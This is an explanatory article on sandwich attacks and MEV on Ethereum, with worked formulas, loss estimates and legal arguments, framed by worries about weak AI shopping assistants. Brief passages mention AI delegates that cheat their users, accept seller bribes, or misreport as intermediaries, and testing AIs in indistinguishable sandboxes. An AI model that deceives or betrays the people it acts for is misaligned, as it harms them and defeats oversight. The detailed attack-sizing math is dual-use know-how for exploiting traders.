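# Protecting simple orders and weak AI assistants from more capable traders

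## Fixed orders in open markets

A blockchain exchange is a program that lets people trade one digital token for another without first handing their money to a company. Most people use it by sending a fixed order, a signed instruction that cannot change after they send it. For example, a user might order a swap of 10,000 USDC for ETH and accept up to 1% less than the quoted amount. USDC is a token meant to be worth one US dollar, and ETH is the currency of Ethereum, the blockchain on which researchers have studied this subject most. Other people can often read such an order before it takes effect, and some run software that predicts the order's effect and profits from it at the sender's expense. AI assistants that shop and bargain for people now raise a similar worry, since a weak assistant may face a much stronger one on the seller's side.

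### From sending to settlement

Suppose ETH costs 2,500 USDC, so the exchange quotes 4 ETH for the 10,000 USDC. With the 1% allowance, called the slippage tolerance, the trade goes through if it returns at least 3.96 ETH. Traders need some allowance because other people's trades may go through first and move the price.

After a trader places an order, it passes through several stages, which Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) trace in *No Place to Hide*. An application such as a wallet builds and signs the transaction (a signed instruction to a blockchain). A submission channel then relays it to a block producer, who places it in a block, a batch of transactions that the network settles together. They find that each stage leaks on at least one blockchain.

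A liquidity pool is a program that holds two tokens, here USDC and ETH, and uses a formula to set its price from the amounts it holds. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) describes how each purchase of a token raises the price for the next buyer and each sale lowers it, so the order in which people trade matters a good deal.

Unless the trader has chosen a private route, the order first enters the mempool, where transactions wait to be included in a block. Anyone can read the mempool, and searchers, who run bots that look for profits from pending transactions, read it constantly. A searcher who finds the 10,000 USDC order can buy ETH just before it and sell just after it. This is called a sandwich attack, and it leaves the trader with closer to 3.96 ETH than 4.

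To get that sequence, the searcher bundles the trader's order between two of its own and offers to pay a block builder to include the bundle. Builders assemble whole blocks, decide the order of the transactions in them, and bid to have their blocks used. A validator, picked at random by the network for each twelve-second slot, chooses which block to propose. The validator almost always takes the highest bid and signs the block before seeing its full contents, according to Grieve and Seira's *The Key Neutrality of Baselayer Markets*, a 2025 submission to the US Securities and Exchange Commission from the crypto investor Paradigm. The pool calculates how much ETH it owes the trader only when the block executes. If the amount is at least 3.96 ETH, the pool pays it. Otherwise, the trade is canceled.

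MEV is the money that someone can earn by choosing, adding or reordering transactions. Daian and colleagues introduced the term in April 2019 as "miner-extractable value", because miners then did the job that validators and builders do now. In one block they examined, a single trade exploiting a pricing error earned 101.6 ETH, while the standard reward for producing the block was 3 ETH. Ethereum replaced its miners with validators in 2022, and the M now stands for "maximal". MEV includes profits from attacks on traders, but also from other trades, such as when a bot buys on one exchange and sells on another, which brings their prices back into line.

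### What a delegate can express

A delegate is anything that acts in a market for a person, such as an order, a script or an AI assistant. Delegates differ in expressiveness, meaning how many conditions and responses they can include. The term was already used in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies the rules of markets and auctions. *A Theory of Expressiveness in Mechanisms* (Benisch, Sadeh and Sandholm, 2008) gives a formal theory of it. Four delegates trying to buy the same ETH illustrate the range.

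| Delegate | Example | What can still vary after sending |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional order | Swap 10,000 USDC at whatever price the pool gives | Only the amount received |
| Order with a price limit | The same, but cancel below 3.96 ETH | Whether the trade happens |
| Order with several conditions | Ask for 4.02 ETH at first, lower the demand block by block to 3.96, expire after two minutes | The terms, along a path the trader fixed in advance |
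| Adaptive agent | A program that watches the market and may split the trade, wait or go elsewhere | Whatever the program chooses in the light of new information |

The order with several conditions is modelled on a proposal in *Order flow, auctions and centralisation II* (2022), a post on the forum of Flashbots, an Ethereum research group. The trader writes into the order a fee or price that changes over time, and in effect runs a small auction without having to trust an auctioneer. Someone fills the order as soon as its terms become worthwhile. The curve that the fee or price follows is hard to choose, because asking for too much means a long wait and asking for too little gives money away. According to the post, most users want to click a button and "maybe adjust a slider at most", so a wallet would have to choose the curve for them.

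More expressiveness is not always better. *Simplicity-expressiveness tradeoffs in mechanism design* (Dütting, Fischer and Parkes, 2011) treats restricting what participants can say as a choice with benefits and drawbacks. In *Flash Boys 2.0*, for example, Daian and colleagues studied bots that competed for an early place in a block by bidding up the fees they paid. They compared a blind bot, which raises its bid at fixed intervals without looking at its rival's bids, with a bot that waits for the rival's bid and then tops it. The second bot is more expressive, but they proved that some blind strategy does better when news of a bid takes longer to arrive than the time between the blind bot's raises.

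Xinyuan Sun, a researcher at Flashbots, drew the contrast between simple and capable delegates more starkly in a May 2023 talk, *Intelligence Beyond Commitment Devices*. In the slides, Sun presents MEV as a matter of "dumb user transactions" meeting smart searchers, and describes slower parties losing out to "commitments with more agency". "Agency" here is close in meaning to "expressiveness", a word the slides don't use. Sun mainly emphasizes speed, because bots can play an entire game against one another between two blocks while an ordinary order waits.

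"Dumb" is a slightly misleading word for a fixed order, though, because the order doesn't reason at all and the person who wrote it may be an expert trader. The order is limited because it can't state or do anything beyond its fixed terms. An AI assistant can have the opposite problem. It may be free to ask questions, make counteroffers and walk away, and still pay too much because it misjudges what the item is worth. Giving it more options won't fix that low capability.

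A delegate can also be disloyal and serve somebody else. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes AI agents that want assurance about one another's inner workings but prefer not to reveal their own. They would probably have an intermediary do the checking. It could then take bribes to misreport without risk, because no single agent would have the evidence to expose it. *Order flow, auctions and centralisation II* raises the same concern about auctioneers who handle users' orders and might accept side payments from the bidders.

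These three faults can look identical to an outside observer, who sees only that the person paid 1% too much. A price limit that the pool enforces caps the loss in every case, which is a large part of its appeal. Losses smaller than the cap need very different remedies depending on the fault. For example, a more capable assistant helps a person whose old one reasoned badly, but it is worse than the old one if it accepts money from the seller.

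### Rehearsing someone else's order

Sun and colleagues describe a transaction as a program to which a trader delegates decisions. This is literally true even of a currency swap, where the program determines whether 3.97 ETH is good enough in the trader's absence.

Other people can also run a program ahead of time. A builder has copies of the order and the pool's current balances, so it can simulate the result, then try again with a purchase placed in front, then with a larger purchase, and so on, keeping the most profitable sequence. The failed attempts never reach the blockchain and use only computing time. Sun and colleagues write that the parties who order transactions can simulate the others "an infinite number of times". In practice they are limited to as many simulations as a computer can finish before the block closes, but the trader's order runs for real exactly once.

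Searchers can simulate any order they can see, even if they don't understand it. *Ethereum is a Dark Forest* (Robinson and Konstantopoulos, 2020) describes bots called generalized frontrunners, which look for any pending transaction they could profit from by copying it and replacing the sender's address with their own. These bots can even execute the transaction privately and copy only the profitable steps inside it.

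A player can benefit from being open to simulation. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn the other's move in advance. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, it earns $50,000, which the two sides split. If Bobble has told it to cheat, it takes the whole $150,000. When Alice has no way to check, she expects the AI to cheat and walks away, so neither side gains anything. If she can spend $7,000 to test the AI in a sandbox, and the AI cannot tell the test from the real thing, there is an equilibrium in which Bobble plays honest 93% of the time and Alice tests five times out of six. On average, this leaves Alice $16,250 and Bobble $25,000 better off than if she walks away.

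Simulation helps there because only a lack of trust prevented a good deal. But whatever the searcher gains on the price, the trader loses, so their dealings are close to a zero-sum game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation benefits only the simulator in zero-sum games. They also construct a game in which simulation hurts both players, because their cooperation depended on the simulated player's privacy.

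Being adaptive doesn't by itself protect an agent either. The theory is about AI agents, and it starts from the premise that someone who has an agent's source code can run a copy and watch what it does. An agent with a thousand possible responses is harder to read by eye than a swap with a price limit, but whether it is harder to predict depends on whether the other side can get a copy and how many resources each trial run takes.

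### Why nobody has to break a rule

Ethereum has no rule that the earlier order goes first. Such a rule would be hard to add because each computer in the network keeps its own list of pending transactions, and two computers on different continents may receive the same two orders in opposite sequence. In a sandwich, every transaction is valid and pays its fee. The trader broadcast the order to a public network, and the price stayed within the 1% the trader had allowed.

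Grieve and Seira make all these points to argue that US securities law should not treat such trading as fraud or insider dealing. They have an interest in the matter, because Paradigm has invested in Flashbots. They also quote the opposing view from a Bank for International Settlements bulletin. According to the bulletin, Ethereum's design allows "front-running and other forms of market manipulation", and most jurisdictions ban front-running. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a blockchain's rules determine which blocks are valid but not what a legislature ought to forbid. Grieve and Seira are right, however, about the blockchain's own rules, and those are the rules that matter to someone with a pending order, because the network will not reject a block for containing a sandwich.

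In a traditional market, the typical front-runner is a broker who abuses a client's confidence. Daian and colleagues point out that a decentralized exchange has no broker, so the advantage goes to whoever is well placed in the infrastructure. This is usually a stranger who has made the trader no promises.

### The worst price a person will accept

Much of the searcher's planning depends on the trader's reservation price, which is the highest price a buyer will accept or the lowest a seller will. A buyer who places a limit order on a stock exchange states this price directly. A trader using a pool sets it through a slippage tolerance. For example, accepting no less than 3.96 ETH for 10,000 USDC means paying up to about 2,525 USDC for each ETH. The tolerance is often the wallet's default, and the trader may never have thought about it, but the pool still enforces it. A searcher who reads it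 therefore learns how far to push the price before the trade cancels and the plan fails.

Someone who tells an AI assistant to buy a laptop for no more than $1,200 has also stated a reservation price. If a suitable laptop normally sells for $1,000, the other $200 is safe as long as the seller doesn't learn the limit. The order must include its limit because the pool needs a number to check against, whereas the assistant can in principle keep the budget private. But a seller may be able to persuade an assistant to spend $1,250, while persuasion can't make a pool complete the swap at 3.95 ETH.

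Some services try to hide some of an order's details, as an assistant can. One of them, MEVBlocker, shows users' private transactions to searchers, who bid for the right to trade immediately after them. According to Heimbach and colleagues, MEVBlocker removes the slippage tolerance before searchers see the transactions.

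## How a sandwich attack works

Uniswap, the most popular exchange built on liquidity pools, made its name with a pricing formula called the constant-product rule, under which the product of a pool's two balances must stay the same after every trade. If a pool holds X USDC and Y ETH and a trader puts in q USDC, the pool now has X + q USDC and must be left with XY/(X + q) ETH. It pays out the rest:

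ETH paid out = Y − XY/(X + q) = Yq/(X + q)

For example, a pool that holds 1,000,000 USDC and 500 ETH has a starting price of 2,000 USDC per ETH. Ignoring fees for now, a trader who spends 10,000 USDC gets 4.9505 ETH, slightly less than the 5 ETH they would get at the starting price, because the purchase itself pushes the price up. The exchange includes this effect in its quote, so a 1% slippage tolerance is measured from 4.9505 ETH, and the order goes through if it returns at least 4.9010 ETH.

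### The largest front-run

The searcher wants to buy as much ETH as possible ahead of the trader without causing the pool to cancel the trader's order. Call the size of this front-run a. Afterward the pool holds X + a USDC and XY/(X + a) ETH, and the same rule gives the trader

XYq / ((X + a)(X + a + q)) ETH.

The order goes through only if this is at least (1 − τ)Yq/(X + q), where τ is the slippage tolerance. Both sides contain Yq, which cancels out and leaves

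(X + a)(X + a + q) ≤ X(X + q)/(1 − τ).

The left side grows with a, so the largest permitted front-run makes the two sides equal. Solving the quadratic equation gives

a = ½ [ √((2X + q)² + 4τX(X + q)/(1 − τ)) − (2X + q) ].

*How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?* (Lin, Li and Lai, 2026) and *Towards a Theory of Maximal Extractable Value I* (Kulkarni, Diamandis and Chitra, 2023) both arrive at this expression. In the example, it equals 5,062.88 USDC.

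For small tolerances and modest orders, a ≈ τX/2, or 5,000 USDC here. The size of the trader's order has little effect on a, though it greatly affects the searcher's profit. Even if the trader were spending only a few dollars, the searcher could still put in about 5,038 USDC before the order failed.

Lin and colleagues also prove that, without fees, a larger front-run always earns more profit, so the searcher earns the most by going up to the limit. A front-run half that size would earn about half as much. The table shows the full attack.

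| Trade | What changes hands | USDC in pool | ETH in pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,000,000.00 | 500.0000 |
| Front-run | Searcher pays 5,062.88 USDC for 2.5187 ETH | 1,005,062.88 | 497.4813 |
| Trader's order | Trader pays 10,000 USDC for 4.9010 ETH | 1,015,062.88 | 492.5803 |
| Back-run | Searcher sells 2.5187 ETH for 5,163.87 USDC | 1,009,899.01 | 495.0990 |

The trader receives 4.90099 ETH, which is exactly 99% of the 4.950495 ETH quoted. The searcher gains 100.99 USDC and ends with no ETH.

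### Where the profit comes from

The last row of the table gives a shortcut to the general formula. The searcher has sold back all the ETH it bought, so the pool is missing only the ETH that the trader received. The constant-product rule then fixes how much USDC the pool must hold. The pool has kept 9,899.01 of the trader's 10,000 USDC, and the searcher has the remaining 100.99. The pool would have charged the same 9,899.01 USDC for 4.9010 ETH without the attack.

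In symbols, the pool ends with Y − (1 − τ)Yq/(X + q) ETH, which simplifies to Y(X + τq)/(X + q). It must therefore hold X(X + q)/(X + τq) USDC. Subtracting that from the X + q that would otherwise be there gives

profit = τq(X + q)/(X + τq).

Heimbach and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory*, get the same result by following the three trades separately. When the order is small compared with the pool, the profit is close to τq, the tolerance times the amount spent. A searcher can make roughly 100 USDC from a trader who spends 10,000 USDC with a 1% tolerance.

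They also prove that the searcher's profit can't exceed the trader's loss, but this depends on how the loss is valued. The trader is missing 0.0495 ETH. At the price they use, which is the pool's price just after the trader's order, the missing ETH is worth about 102 USDC, slightly more than the profit. At the original price of 2,000 USDC, it is worth only 99 USDC, slightly less than the profit. The difference is small here, but it is a reason not to treat profit and harm as interchangeable when adding up thousands of attacks.

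The price limit caps the searcher's profit. Under the formula, with no limit (τ = 1) and no fees, that profit approaches the full 10,000 USDC as the front-run grows.

### Fees and the trades too small to attack

Most pools charge a fee on every trade and pay it to liquidity providers, the people who supplied the pool's tokens. On Uniswap v2, the fee is 0.3% of the amount the trader puts in. A searcher pays it twice, once when buying and once when selling, so many orders aren't worth attacking.

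The trader's purchase raises the price by about 2q/X, which is 2% in the example. The searcher's round trip costs about 2f, where f is the pool's fee, or 0.6%. So each USDC in the front-run earns roughly 2(q/X − f). Multiplying by the front-run of about τX/2, and subtracting the cost c of getting the two transactions into a block, gives

profit ≈ τ(q − fX) − c.

*The Walls Have Ears* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a matching condition in which an attack succeeds if τq is larger than the transaction costs plus a share 1 − (1 − f)² of the front-run. That share is almost exactly 2f.

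With f = 0.3%, the approximation gives a profit of 0.01 × (10,000 − 3,000) = 70 USDC before transaction costs. Under v2's rules, where the fees stay in the pool, the exact profit is 70.16 USDC. The fee lowers the trader's quote to 4.9358 ETH and the minimum to 4.8864 ETH. The searcher can now put in 5,070.45 USDC, for which it gets 2.5149 ETH. The trader then receives exactly the minimum, and the searcher sells its ETH for 5,140.61 USDC. Uniswap's third version (v3) keeps the fees separate from the pool's balances, which lowers the profit slightly, to 70.04 USDC.

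The searcher paid the liquidity providers about 31 USDC in fees on its two trades. Heimbach and Wattenhofer point out that liquidity providers also gain from sandwich attacks, because the attacks add trading volume.

The approximation gets less accurate as orders get larger. For a 50,000 USDC purchase from the same pool, it gives a profit of 470 USDC, while the exact profit is 491. But it is accurate near the order size where attacks become profitable, which matters most for ordinary traders. It gives a searcher's break-even point as a purchase of 3,000 USDC, or 0.3% of the pool's USDC, and the exact figure is about 3,020.

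This break-even point doesn't depend on the tolerance. If the trader's purchase moves the price by less than the searcher pays in fees, a larger front-run only adds to the searcher's fees. In Heimbach and Wattenhofer's simulations, very small trades are likewise safe even with a high tolerance. A pool with a 1% fee would also make the 10,000 USDC order unattractive to attack, but the trader would pay the higher fee on every trade.

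Transaction costs raise the threshold further, to about fX + c/τ, so it now depends on the tolerance. Heimbach and Wattenhofer assumed a cost of $4 per transaction in their main tests, or $8 for both of the searcher's trades. At that cost, a trader with a 1% tolerance could buy up to about 3,800 USDC worth of ETH from the example pool without attracting an attack. With a 0.5% tolerance, the limit would be about 4,600 USDC.

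Fees also cap the size of profitable attacks on orders that have no limit. A searcher pays a fee on the whole amount each way, so past a certain size, a larger front-run earns it less. In the example pool, Heimbach and Wattenhofer's formula puts the best front-run against such an order at about 2.3 million USDC. It would earn the searcher roughly 4,900 USDC and leave the trader with 0.45 ETH for their 10,000 USDC. Most searchers would need the 2.3 million USDC only briefly, because they get it back within the same block.

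These exact figures apply only to the constant-product rule, but pools with other pricing rules can also be attacked. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the attack for any pool whose payout follows a fixed formula. The searcher sizes the front-run so that the trader receives only the stated minimum, then sells after the trade. Lin and colleagues cite a result by Andreas Park that every pricing rule in a broad family allows sandwich attacks if orders are visible. Uniswap v3 lets liquidity providers concentrate their tokens within a price range, and inside one such range it behaves like a constant-product pool with larger balances.

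### Other ways to profit from a pending order

A sandwich combines two trades that people can also make separately. The first is a front-run, in which someone buys before a pending order because they know the order will raise the price. Eskandari, Moosavi and Clark (2019), in *SoK*, reserve the term "front-running" for reacting to a specific transaction before it takes effect. Acting on general private information is closer to insider trading, and reacting after a trade has gone through is ordinary arbitrage.

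A plain front-run harms the trader as much as a sandwich does. By the third row of the table, the trader has already received 4.9010 ETH instead of 4.9505, and nothing the searcher does afterward changes that. The searcher sells straight away to turn the higher price into USDC without betting on where ETH goes next.

The second half on its own, called a back-run, is quite different. Suppose nobody interferes with the 10,000 USDC order, which pushes this pool's price up to about 2,040 USDC while ETH still trades at 2,000 on other exchanges. Someone can now buy 4.9505 ETH elsewhere for 9,901 USDC and sell it to the pool for 10,000. This trade earns 99 USDC and returns the pool to its starting balances. Lin and colleagues give the general formula for the profit as q²/(X + q).

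The back-run alone earns nearly as much as the sandwich, but it costs the trader nothing extra. The trader had already paid the 99 USDC by moving the price, and without a back-run the pool would have kept it. Order-flow auctions such as MEVBlocker can therefore allow back-runs and return part of the money to their users. According to Heimbach and colleagues, these services reject bids that involve front-running or sandwiching, however high the bid.

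Displacement means taking the user's opportunity outright. *Maximal Extractable Value in Decentralized Finance* (2024) gives the example of a transaction that contains the solution to a problem that carries a reward. A searcher copies the solution, pays a higher fee and collects the reward first. Eskandari and colleagues list similar cases, including registering a domain name that another person was about to register and stealing a report of a software bug to claim the bounty. Displacement doesn't require the victim's transaction to succeed, unlike a sandwich, which earns nothing unless the trader's order goes through.

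Displacement clearly harms the user, and a price limit is little help because it can stop a bad trade but can't recover a reward that someone else has already claimed. Even trying to cancel an order can alert other traders. Eskandari and colleagues describe traders on exchanges with standing offers who spot a pending cancellation and accept the old offer before the cancellation takes effect, leaving the user with a price they had tried to withdraw.

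They add a rarer type, suppression, in which the attacker only wants to delay other people. Their one example is Fomo3D, a gambling game won by the last person to buy a ticket before a timer ran out. In August 2018 the winner took 10,469 ETH, then worth about $2.1 million. The winner seems to have bought a ticket with about three minutes left and then flooded the network with high-fee transactions to block everyone else's purchases.

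### Keeping the three trades together

The calculations so far assume that nothing else happens in the pool during the attack. Searchers once had to rely on fees for this. *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (2021) describes attackers offering a higher fee than the victim on their first trade and a lower one on their second, so that the miner would place the two trades on either side of the victim's. This often worked but was not guaranteed. Bundles now remove most of that risk when the victim's order is public.

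Heimbach and colleagues sort sandwiches by how closely the trades sit together:

- In a tight sandwich, the front-run, the victim's order and the back-run are three consecutive transactions in one block.
- A within-block sandwich has the same sequence in one block, but with at least one other transaction in between.
- A cross-block sandwich spreads the sequence over two or more blocks.
- An evasive sandwich splits the buying or selling into several trades, or uses separate accounts for the two sides.

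One study found that only 0.2% of sandwiches on Ethereum's public mempool crossed from one block into another. Some sandwiches that look spread out are really two attacks that share transactions. The attacker buys in two pools with one transaction, lets a victim trade in each, and sells in both pools with a second transaction, probably to save on fees. Spread-out sandwiches are much more common when attackers can't see the victim's order or place it precisely.

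Evasive sandwiches turned up in large numbers only on Solana, a blockchain that competes with Ethereum. In one attack, an account spent 0.75 SOL (Solana's currency) on a token and passed the tokens to a second account within the same transaction. A victim then bought 0.01 SOL worth, and the second account sold everything for 0.75083 SOL. In another, the attacker used one account but sold in two equal halves, for a profit of 0.122 SOL. A detector that looks for one purchase and one matching sale by the same account would miss both attacks. Heimbach and colleagues think the attackers are probably trying to avoid detection, although they note that selling slowly can also get a better price.

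A hundred transactions can come between the front-run and the back-run without affecting the profit, as long as none of them trades in the same pool. A single trade in that pool can ruin the attack, and how it does so depends on where it falls in the sequence.

If someone else buys ETH after the front-run but before the trader, even a small purchase pushes the trader's payout below the minimum. The pool then cancels the order, and the searcher is left holding ETH it bought only for the attack. Searchers who expect other buyers can use a smaller front-run, which leaves some room above the minimum but reduces their profit. If someone sells ETH at that point instead, the trader gets a better price and the searcher earns less.

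A trade that lands after the victim's order but before the back-run can be worse for the searcher. In the fee-free example, ETH costs about 2,061 USDC in the pool just after the trader's purchase and 2,000 elsewhere. If an arbitrageur acts at that point, they sell ETH into the pool until the prices match and make about 224 USDC. The searcher's 2.5187 ETH, which cost 5,063 USDC, then sells for only 5,012, so the attack loses 51 USDC. The trader is no better off, because they have already received the minimum. A failed sandwich can therefore cost its victim exactly as much as a successful one, so counting only profitable attacks understates the harm.

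The evidence fits this account. Heimbach and colleagues studied attacks on private Ethereum transactions and found an extra trade in the same pool between the attacker's two trades in 96.2% of the unprofitable attacks, but only 22.4% of the profitable ones. An extra trade can also help the attacker, since another buyer who arrives after the victim pushes the price up further.

### Sandwiches across blockchains

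A searcher can sometimes learn about an order before it reaches the blockchain where it will execute. People move funds between blockchains through services called bridges, and some bridges also swap the funds on arrival. Li and colleagues show that two of these, Symbiosis and deBridge, publish the details of the coming swap on the first blockchain, including the pool, the amount and the minimum payout. The swap takes place on the second blockchain seconds later, so an attacker can buy there first without watching that blockchain's mempool.

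In one case on Ethereum, an attacker bought the token seven blocks before the victim's swap and sold it five blocks after, for a return of 21.4%. A conventional bot sandwiched the same swap between those two trades and made 0.8%. An attacker who buys early runs more risk, because other trades may reach the pool before it sells.

Among about 4.8 million bridge transactions up to April 2026, Li and colleagues identified 19,390 possible attacks of this kind, with a combined profit of about $558,000. These figures are probably less reliable than the description of the mechanism, because the researchers looked for a purchase before the victim's swap and a similar-sized sale within 100 blocks after it, a pattern that ordinary trading can produce by chance. The rates of return in the sample are spread roughly evenly around zero, as one would expect if many of the matches were coincidences. Heimbach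 and colleagues reduce this risk in their own count by including only bots that sandwich repeatedly, usually profit from it, and do it in at least a quarter of their trades.

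## How much is taken, and who keeps it

Most estimates of what sandwich attacks cost Ethereum traders come from EigenPhi, a data service that searches finished blocks for such attacks. According to its data, traders lost about $60 million from November 2024 to October 2025, with monthly losses falling from nearly $10 million to about $2.5 million. One bot, jaredfromsubway.eth, made about 70% of the attacks. Attackers kept only about 5% of their takings as profit.

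Published summaries of these data disagree on the number of attacks. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering* (Mizrach and Yoshida, 2025, revised September 2026) uses EigenPhi's records and counts 124,946 attacks in October 2024 alone. That is slightly more than one attack for every two blocks, since Ethereum adds about 7,200 blocks a day. EigenPhi's averages for March 2026 imply about 62,000 attacks in 30 days. Unless attacks nearly stopped between those months, the total for the year was well over half a million.

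Some of the confusion may arise because some sources count attacks and others count victims, and one attack can have several victims. Heimbach, Schertenleib and Wattenhofer (2023), in *The Potential of Self-Regulation for Front-Running Prevention on Decentralized Exchanges*, count more than 130,000 victims' transactions for August 2024. The two counts are usually close. For example, *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 2,932 attacks on privately sent orders in November and December 2024, with 3,126 victims.

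### A $1.79 million loss on a $1.44 trade

Dollar totals are less reliable than counts because someone has to price every token involved. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a 2026 post on the Flashbots forum, covers 30 days in which EigenPhi reported $4.749 million in profits for sandwich bots. Three attacks made up 99% of that profit and 78% of traders' reported losses. The post traces each attack and finds that the bots earned almost nothing from them.

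In one case, a trader spent $1.44 on a little-known token called NSWP, and EigenPhi wrongly reported a loss of $1.79 million. The token's program takes a 90% fee on every trade. Before the victim's trade, a bot spent 9.6481 ETH on 74,009 tokens but received only about 7,400 after the fee. It sold those afterwards for 9.6487 ETH. EigenPhi's software missed the fee, so it recorded the bot as still holding more than 66,000 tokens and valued them at the inflated price implied by the sale. The bot actually gained $1.22 and spent the same amount on transaction fees, and the trader can't have lost more than $1.44.

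The largest of the three errors came from a swap of about 50 cents for a ten-billionth of a COW token, which implies a price of $5 billion per token. At that price, the bot's remaining 0.000473 COW came to $2.36 million, although it would have sold for less than a cent. The two victims lost at most $113 between them. In the third attack, the bot made a profit of 19 cents, but EigenPhi missed most of the bot's final sale and so counted roughly the bot's whole purchase, about $544,000, as profit.

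Correcting these three attacks lowers the average profit from about $76 to less than $1, and the average cost to a victim from roughly $98 to $22. With the corrections, the bots made about $50,000 in profit after $1.404 million in costs, so they took in about $1.45 million over the 30 days. The post checked only three attacks, and smaller errors may remain in either direction. Flashbots has an interest in how harmful MEV looks, since its software runs much of the trade in block space, but the transactions are public, so anyone can check the post's arithmetic.

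The corrected losses equal about $3.70 per $100,000 traded on Ethereum's exchanges. This average makes public orders look safer than they are, because about 95% of trading volume now goes through private channels, according to the post. If nearly all the losses fell on the other 5%, traders who used the public mempool lost about $74 per $100,000.

Older totals may have the same problem. Mizrach and Yoshida quote an EigenPhi estimate of $81.1 million in net profits from the end of November 2022 to October 2024, which averages about $3.5 million a month. The estimate for October 2024 is only $337,279. More competition between bots could explain part of the drop, but so could a few mispriced tokens in the earlier months.

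The fees searchers pay are easier to measure because they are in ETH, which has a reliable price. Mizrach and Yoshida estimate that sandwich attacks generated $7.89 million in fees in October 2024. This supports EigenPhi's figure of nearly $10 million a month for late 2024 and means searchers kept only about 4% of the combined fees and profit.

### Why the searcher keeps so little

Mizrach and Yoshida give the example of an attack on May 10, 2025, in which a trader spent 0.83 ETH on a token called RATO in a Uniswap v2 pool. A searcher bought RATO before the trade for 1.5869 ETH and sold it afterward for 1.6416 ETH, a gain of about $128. The searcher paid most of that gain in fees, including 0.0527 ETH on the sale (the back-run), and kept $4.32.

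The trader received 157.4 million RATO. Mizrach and Yoshida estimate the shortfall at almost 10 million, assuming that without the attack the trader would have paid the searcher's average price. But the trader's order was smaller than the searcher's, so it would have gotten a better price. Applying the constant-product rule and v2's 0.3% fee to the three trades gives a shortfall of about 13 million RATO, worth nearly $150. This is 7.6% of what the trader would have received without the attack, and a loss that large was possible only because the trader's slippage tolerance was at least 7.6%.

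The searcher paid $124 to earn $128 because other searchers could see the same order. Only one searcher can have the places immediately before and after the order, so they bid for those places. Lin and colleagues model this as an auction. Two or more searchers each submit one sealed bid along with the size of their front-run, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. In the model, the searchers have the same information and costs, and care only about their average profit.

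In the earlier example of a 10,000 USDC order with a 1% tolerance and no pool fee, the sandwich earned 100.99 USDC. If carrying out the attack costs 8 USDC, the right to do it is worth 92.99. A winning bid of 80 would leave the searcher 12.99, so a rival could offer 81 and take the attack instead. Any bid below 92.99 can be beaten in the same way, while a winning bid of 95 would lose money. Lin and colleagues prove that in every pure-strategy equilibrium (a stable outcome in which nobody randomizes their bid), the winner pays the full 92.99. The party selling the slot therefore collects the entire expected net profit, even with only two bidders.

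When searchers don't know the order's exact size, they bid their expected profit, averaged over the possible sizes, so the winner can gain or lose on a particular attack but breaks even on average. If the expected profit doesn't cover the cost of the attack, nobody bids and no sandwich takes place.

Real searchers differ, and a bot with 70% of the market presumably has some advantage. If its costs are $5 lower than its closest rival's, it can bid just above the rival's break-even bid and keep about $5. A margin of 4% or 5% suggests that the leading bot's advantage is worth little compared with what its victims lose.

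Part of each fee is a base charge that the Ethereum network destroys, and the builder gets the rest. In October 2024, back-runs had an average fee of 0.0248 ETH, about ten times the average for the other two trades in the sandwich. This fits the bidding explanation, since a searcher can put most of its bid into the last transaction.

Builders don't keep all of this money either, because they bid against one another to have a validator choose their block. Mizrach and Yoshida find that builders paid validators an average of 0.1554 ETH per block, and that fees on back-runs funded about 9.6% of it. If builders were evenly matched, the auction result would apply again and validators would collect everything. But two builders now produce nearly 80% of blocks, so builders probably keep more than the simple model predicts. EigenPhi estimated that 72% of all MEV revenue went to validators in early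 2023, before the market became so concentrated.

### The price of an early place

Mizrach and Yoshida also estimate what ordinary users would have to pay for an early place in the block. They fitted a statistical model to 35.8 million transactions from October 2024 to see what raised a transaction's chance of landing in the first quarter of its block. In their detailed results for October 1, when a transaction reached the mempool made no significant difference. Being the front-run in a sandwich raised the chance by 48 percentage points, more than any other characteristic they tested.

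A sender who offered about $0.002 more in fees could raise that chance by one percentage point. Multiplying by 100 to reach certainty gives about $0.20 per transaction, or nearly $7.2 million for the whole month. Mizrach and Yoshida describe this as what users would pay to keep their place in line.

The $7.2 million total is a poor measure of harm. Three-quarters of transactions can't be in the first quarter of the block no matter what they pay, and many senders don't care where they land. The estimate also assumes the last percentage point costs the same as the first. Sandwich attacks account directly for only about $17,000 of the total, because the figure leaves out the bad prices victims receive. An early place wouldn't reliably protect a trader, because a searcher can pay for an earlier one.

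### Abuse or permitted competition

In 2004, regulators fined the major market-making firms on the New York Stock Exchange more than $240 million in total for trading ahead of customers' orders, some of which then went through at worse prices. Trading ahead in this way is mechanically very close to the first half of a sandwich attack.

Grieve and Seira defend searchers by applying the legal tests for insider trading and market manipulation. Insider trading under US law requires someone to breach a duty or misuse confidential information. A searcher uses public information and, unlike a broker, owes the trader no duty. Market manipulation requires deception, such as placing fake orders to give a false impression of demand. They argue that a searcher's trades are real and don't mislead anyone about the price. They acknowledge that the International Monetary Fund and two other international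 bodies share the Bank for International Settlements' view that MEV resembles market abuse.

They also argue on economic grounds that auctions give scarce block space to whoever values it most, and that the proceeds reward validators for securing the network. This argument is weaker for sandwiches. A high bid for arbitrage can reflect the value of correcting a price, but a sandwich bidder can pay a lot only because the victim will lose a lot. As for security, MEV payments made up 41% of validators' median daily revenue from fees and MEV in Mizrach and Yoshida's data, and sandwiches funded about a tenth of those payments. Ending sandwich attacks would therefore have cost validators roughly 4% of that revenue.

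The most important recent US ruling came in a case where trading bots were the victims. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from the bots in 12 seconds by using a flaw in MEV-Boost, the software most validators use to receive builders' bids. Prosecutors charged them with wire fraud and money laundering, and a jury failed to reach a verdict in 2025. On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them because the prosecution hadn't shown that they made any material misrepresentation, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

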